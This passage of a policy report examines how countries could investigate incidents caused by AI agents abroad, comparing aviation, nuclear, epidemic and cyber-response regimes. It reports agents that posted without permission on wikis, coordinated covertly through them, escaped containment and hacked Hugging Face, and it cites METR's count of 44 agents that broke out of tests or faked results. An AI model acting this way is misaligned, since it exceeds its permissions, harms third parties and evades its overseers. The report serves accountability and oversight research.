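Hugging Face could sue for damages as the owner of the computers, but Delangue, its chief executive, told CNN on 31 July that "we don't want to". *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had about 200 people and lacked the legal resources or the will to fight in court. Delangue had asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). LASST's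 founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was not acting.

### Foreign victims in California

Suing in the developer's home state gives a foreign victim access to American disclosure rules, but the court may decline to hear the case. Canadian victims and families sued OpenAI in California after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The cases concern the attacker's use of ChatGPT, which is a chatbot rather than an agent. Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases and argues that any legal action belongs in British Columbia.

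American judges can dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's. They often require the defendant to accept the other court's jurisdiction before they dismiss the case. Foreign victims should ask the judge to also require the developer to preserve its logs and produce them in the foreign case.

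The province of British Columbia has also sued in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Even a government can therefore end up seeking the records through a civil claim in the developer's home state.

### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

Civil claims are expensive for the victim. A contested section 1782 application can cost tens of thousands of dollars in American legal fees, and the claimant must also pay for the case at home and for an expert to read the log. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, while in much of Europe the loser pays a large part of the winner's costs. Consumer organisations can spread the cost by bringing some product liability claims together, but small businesses have no equivalent under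 the Directive.

The public may also learn little from a successful claim. Courts often restrict what a claimant may do with disclosed documents, so the freight company might be unable to show the log to the police or to another victim. Most civil cases settle, and the terms are often confidential. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, without making the terms public. The Product Liability Directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but a case that settles early produces no judgment to publish.

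If the freight company wins in Rotterdam, it can enforce the judgment throughout the EU, including against property in Dublin or Lisbon. California courts also enforce many foreign money judgments, though not foreign fines, but the American company could object that the Dutch court lacked jurisdiction over it. California's statute does not cover an order to hand over a log, because such an order is not a money judgment. The Brazilian firm may own nothing in Europe. If so, the freight company would have to ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment before it could collect anything from the firm.

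## Designing an international response to AI incidents

The moderator of DseWiki had no suspect, no obvious crime and no reason to think that an AI company was involved, so a better cybercrime treaty would not have helped. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) begins once investigators have identified an offence and know which company to ask. An international response to AI incidents would have to begin earlier and keep working when a government refused to help.

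The record suggests five requirements for an international response. Victims need early notice, because the main AI laws do not require a developer to tell people abroad what its agent did to them. Somebody has to preserve the logs within days, since developers often delete them after a month and mutual legal assistance takes much longer. Investigators must be able to establish the facts without proving a crime, because the harm may have been unintended. The victim state needs access to evidence that is mostly in the developer's home state. It also needs a fallback in case the home state refuses to help, as the United States reportedly did when France investigated X.

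Governments have already met some of these requirements for aircraft accidents, nuclear accidents, epidemics and computer attacks.

### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where the accident happened, called the State of Occurrence, leads the investigation. That country must quickly notify the airline's country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, even if its information is incomplete. Each of them may appoint an accredited representative, who has full access to the relevant evidence and takes part in reading the flight recorders.

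The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it is separate from any proceedings over blame. A state may not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating AI incident reports from liability in the same way. It also recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

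Even this long-established system works unevenly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that for accidents from 2019 to 2023, states had completed only 63 percent of reports in line with their obligations. The sample was 203 accidents, according to IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026). Completion rates ranged from 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19 percent in Africa. An AI agreement that relied on every victim state to run its own investigation would probably have the same problem.

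The Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people in Ahmedabad, shows how much an investigation depends on the state leading it. More than a year later the final report was still pending, and The Wire reported that India's interim statement fell well short of what Annex 13 requires. The United States takes part because an American company designed and built the aircraft. But Eastern Eye reported that India has to show American investigators only its final report in advance, not its interim findings. Britain, which lost more than 50 citizens, has a smaller role. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch passes on to families the information that India has approved for release, according to its *Anniversary Statement* (2026).

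In the Kenyan freight case, Kenya would be the State of Occurrence and lead the investigation. But in aviation the State of Occurrence usually has the wreckage and the recorders, whereas Kenya would have only a damaged database and its own server logs. The more useful evidence would be in Brazil and the United States. Kenya's access to evidence would therefore be closer to Britain's in the Air India case than to India's.

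Two lesser-known rules in Annex 13 fit AI agents better. If an aircraft involved in an accident lands outside the state where the accident happened, the state of registration or the airline's state must give the investigating state the flight recorder data on request. And if a serious incident happens in a state that doesn't know about it, the state of registration or the airline's state must notify that state. An AI agreement could put the same duties on the developer's home state.

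AI incidents also differ from aviation accidents in number. IATA counted 51 accidents worldwide in 2025, while OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by late September 2026. Investigators could not examine every such case as thoroughly as a plane crash, so they would need a way to choose which ones to investigate in depth.

### Nuclear accidents

In April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone about the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. As *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) summarises it, a state must immediately notify other countries of an accident that may affect their radiological safety. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and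 must answer their requests for further information as far as it reasonably can.

The convention puts the duty to report on the country likely to know most about the accident, as an AI agreement would need to. Its weakness is that this country also decides whether the accident is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country ever reported an accident.

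Neighbouring countries could measure the ruthenium themselves, but an agent's posts on a wiki look like spam, so a victim state may have no evidence of its own if the home state keeps quiet. The convention also does not provide for independent investigations, and states may opt out of its dispute settlement procedures.

### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it risks spreading internationally, and whether it risks leading to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, states must report even a single case.

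The regulations also offer the best fallback of the four models. WHO can use information from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the state concerned to verify it. The state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the risk is serious enough.

States do not always comply with the International Health Regulations. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, after the deadline. The regulations impose no penalty for a late reply. Prompt reporting can also hurt the state that reports. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

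An AI agreement could copy the short deadlines and the use of outside information, but the home state's government may know nothing until the developer tells it, so the deadline would have to start with the developer. If it started only when the developer finished its own assessment, a slow review could delay the notice for months.

### National cyber-response teams

After the Morris worm of 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks on the internet. Most countries now have a national team that warns organisations about attacks, helps them recover and contacts its counterparts abroad. Many of these teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association, or to regional groups such as APCERT in the Asia-Pacific. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes membership of such a network among its criteria for rating how well countries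 can exchange information about AI risks.

Computer incident response teams already handle intrusions, so they could pass on a warning about an AI agent without waiting for a new treaty. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, supports these teams, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes extending that support to AI incidents that are not cyberattacks.

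Computer security incident response teams rely on goodwill, and most have little power to demand records from a company. They also focus on stopping attacks, which does not require them to find out how a developer trained an AI model. Political disputes can interrupt their cooperation. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

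| | Aircraft accidents | Nuclear accidents | Epidemics | Cyber-response teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Required, even if incomplete | Required, if the state thinks others may be affected | Required within 24 hours of assessment | Voluntary |
| Preservation of evidence | Required of the State of Occurrence | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary |
| Fact-finding without a crime | Full investigation | Information from the state concerned | Verification by WHO | Technical analysis |
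| Access for affected states | Full for some, limited for those that only lost citizens | Answers to questions | Information through WHO | Depends on goodwill |
| If the responsible state refuses | Others may investigate with what they have | Talks, then courts unless the state opted out | WHO may share what it knows | Ask another team |

### What exists in December 2026

No worldwide body can order an AI developer to preserve or hand over its logs. Existing international work mostly concerns common definitions, voluntary reports and research.

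The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's reporting template, which focuses on identifying the product and leaves most questions about causes until later. The OECD framework suits agents better because its initial questions cover the context of use, the system's autonomy, any interaction between several systems, and whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor. Neither the framework nor the OECD's definition of an incident obliges anyone to report, and the definition covers only events that led to harm.

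The OECD also runs an AI incident monitor, which collects news reports and attaches AI-generated summaries to them. It has at least three entries on DseWiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents first posted on the wiki on 24 May 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page.

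Someone using the monitor to count incidents by year could therefore count attacks on a German wiki in both 2023 and 2024, although neither happened. The 2023 entry also places the incident in Germany, although the only established location is in Austria, so an investigator relying on it might contact the wrong government. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in correctly, but a separate entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), also wrongly claims that no agents left OpenAI's network.

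Editors could correct the dates and merge the duplicates, but a database built from news would still have recorded DseWiki only after journalists reported on it, more than three months after the first posts. The Federation of American Scientists considers the OECD's system and the AI Incident Database more suitable for public accountability than for government use. Both do help researchers see which kinds of harm the press reports.

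Government AI safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested AI agents jointly, and in December 2025 the network took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. Other members could help Kenya interpret a log, but the network has no power to obtain one.

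The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers encourages companies to share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. The panel assesses research and has no mandate to investigate companies. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits and China's 2025 action plan on AI governance are not binding safety rules, and recommends more practical cooperation, such as compatible event records, reliable identification of models and cross-border safety notices.

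### Current proposals

Sidhu and colleagues offer the most detailed recent proposal for incident reports. A company's first report would include only what it can reasonably provide, such as the system involved, the type of harm and the suspected cause. The company would mark each item as known, estimated or unknown. The body receiving the report would give the incident a number for use in later reports. If countries shared these numbers, Austria and Poland could discover that they were investigating the same group of agents. The proposal does not include an international investigator, and it leaves how to align reporting duties between countries for further research.

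Somebody also has to decide which reports deserve an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, an alert or neither. Under these criteria, a developer's loss of control over its model triggers coordination immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The criteria also group small incidents with the same root cause, which could help when an agent causes minor losses in 30 countries.

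The proposal tests its criteria on ten incidents, some with invented variations. The criteria worked well for a state-backed espionage campaign, but the harm scale did not fit psychological distress or sexual deepfakes. The exercise was useful, but ten cases chosen for the proposal cannot show how often officials would miss a real emergency. The results also depend on what information is available. For example, a victim who sees only spam cannot tell whether AI was a cause, as Criterion 1 requires.

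In September, Arnold and Llerena proposed a US federal investigative body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. As reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only when clear triggers were met, each investigation would be limited to the incident, and the law could protect some confidential information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier suggested an investigative safety board to analyse the root causes of significant incidents.

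METR has proposed that AI companies track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, these researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That is more access than METR had at OpenAI, where it could not run the research model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Its plan could start sooner than a new federal agency, but without a law it would depend on the companies' consent.

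Even politicians in the developer's home country have struggled to get information by asking for it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, OpenAI refused to answer their questions, Fortune (2026) reported. One of the two, Rep. Greg Casar, also asked for the logs, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI did not release them. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and objected that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A body like the one Arnold and Llerena describe would not have to rely on such requests.

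Neither their proposal nor METR's gives foreign victims a right to take part in an investigation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found a similar domestic focus among several earlier researchers, who borrowed from aviation and nuclear power to design national oversight bodies. An American investigator could meet Congress's requirements without sharing any findings with Kenya, so an international agreement would still have to add the equivalent of accredited representatives.

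### Objections and replies

Companies worry that investigators would expose their trade secrets, especially if the investigators came from a country with a competing AI industry. Aviation rules partly address this concern by barring accredited representatives from disclosing findings without the lead state's consent. The developer could also keep the files on its own premises and let investigators read them there. This would reduce another risk that Pustozerova and colleagues identify, that attackers might target the reporting system itself, because there would be no central archive of agent logs to attract them. A neutral expert would still need to search the original systems in case the developer had left something out.

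The national security objection is stronger. Logs from a hacking test may describe software flaws that nobody has fixed, and sharing the logs with 30 governments would give all of them the means to exploit those flaws. Cyber-response teams already handle this by withholding technical details until the software's maker has released a fix. An AI agreement could adopt the same delay while requiring immediate notice to the victim of when the intrusion happened and which systems the agent entered.

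Governments would probably also exclude military systems, as the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft. The exclusion should depend on what the agent was doing at the time of the incident. If it covered every model that an army uses, it could exempt the leading developers from most investigations.

A third objection is that compulsory reports could make companies less open. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor who fears that companies would hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Bloomberg Government that reports could also lead to lawsuits (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). The AI Incident Database suggests that product liability for software may make companies more reluctant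 to collect information about incidents at all.

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied to Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation, because a company must show in court that it acted reasonably. That is plausible for a company that reported promptly, but less so for one whose report shows that it ignored warnings. Chris Parker, another professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, compares AI incidents to product recalls, where companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot see. Such a system needs incentives for companies to disclose and credible consequences for those that don't.

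OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. It publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, although no law clearly required it to. But, as CTech reported, it did not discuss DseWiki publicly until after the Reuters article, when it acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand. Voluntary disclosure is worth protecting, but victims cannot rely on it. The best compromise is probably to bar the use of prompt reports and staff interviews in court, while leaving the original logs available to police and claimants.

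Distrust between the United States and China will probably prevent joint investigations inside either country's AI companies for now. Neither government would want the other's investigators reading the logs of its leading developers. But exchanging warnings requires much less trust. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the nuclear notification convention during the Cold War, on the day it opened for signature. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that Chinese and European approaches are converging on graded responses and rapid reporting. If a Chinese agent damaged a hospital in Chicago, a warning from Beijing would be useful even if American investigators never saw the agent's logs.

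### DseWiki under a possible agreement

An agreement could combine the most useful rules from the four models:

- A developer must tell a contact point in its home state within 24 hours of learning that its agent has exceeded its permissions on somebody else's system. The duty applies to tests as well as released products, and to incidents with no confirmed harm.
- The contact point has another 24 hours to warn the affected countries. If nobody knows which countries those are, it warns every member.
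- A victim's country can send a query in the other direction, with times, internet addresses and samples of text. The developer must preserve any matching records for a year and reply within 72 hours.
- An independent body in the home state can compel logs and testimony without suspecting a crime. Each affected country can appoint an investigator who sees the same evidence.
- If the home state has not opened an investigation within 30 days, the affected countries can run their own and publish the refusal. Developers must accept the preservation and reply duties as a condition of selling their products in any member country.

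Suppose these rules had applied in May 2026, with the United States, Austria and Germany among the members. According to Willison, agents posted test links on 11 May on the Sandbox page of another wiki, UseModWiki. People use a sandbox page to practise editing, so nobody there would have had a reason to send a query. The agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May. OpenAI's duty to report would not yet have begun unless someone at the company had noticed the posts.

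On 2 June the moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. The design would probably fail here too, because few moderators would report spam to a national cyber-response team, and a busy team might ignore the report. But suppose an analyst in Vienna noticed the name "OpenAIResearcher", checked the wiki's public server logs and sent a query on 5 June. If OpenAI kept its test logs for 30 days, the logs would go back to 6 May and include the earliest test links. The company's reply would be due on 8 June, eight days before the agents began making about 13,000 edits in a week.

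Without that query, the next opportunity would have come on 22 June, when the activity stopped. If OpenAI had shut the agents down because it knew they were posting without permission, it would have had to report by 23 June, and the American contact point would have had to warn other members by 24 June. OpenAI might not have known which sites the agents had used, but it could have supplied samples of their messages. Investigators later found more sites by searching for identical text, so national teams could have started the same search in June. Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, might have heard from the Austrian team about ten weeks before Reuters published its article.

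This step depends on what OpenAI's staff understood. If they stopped the agents for another reason, the deadline would not have started. A company could also avoid learning too much by keeping its internal investigation narrow. Penalizing companies that fail to make reasonable checks would help, but a regulator would have to prove what those checks should have found.

The American investigation body would then have had to decide whether to investigate a flooded hobby site. DseWiki alone might not have met the threshold, but the case would have become stronger as national teams found the other sites and grouped them as one incident. Austria could have appointed an investigator, and so could Germany if the wiki's operator turned out to be there.

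An early investigation might also have helped people who had nothing to do with the wiki. Investigators in late June would have asked OpenAI whether its agents had other ways to leave each other messages. On 5 July, OpenAI's incident leaders missed the importance of a message board in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said the two cases were unrelated, and nobody can know whether an outside question would have changed its response. But the attack did not begin until 9 July, so investigators would have had time to ask.

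If the US government refused to investigate, Austria could begin its own inquiry on 24 July. It could use DseWiki's server logs and, if Poland and Canada had joined, compare them with records from sites in those countries. This would show the scale of the activity and probably confirm its source, but not why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI would still have to preserve its logs as a condition of selling in Austria, and the Austrian government would have to be willing to enforce that condition even if the US government objected.

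The design would fail almost completely if a private person had run the agents at home on an open-weight model. The model's developer would have no logs to preserve and no way of knowing about the posts. Austria would have to trace the internet address to find the person who ran the agents, and police could search that person's computer only in connection with a criminal offence.
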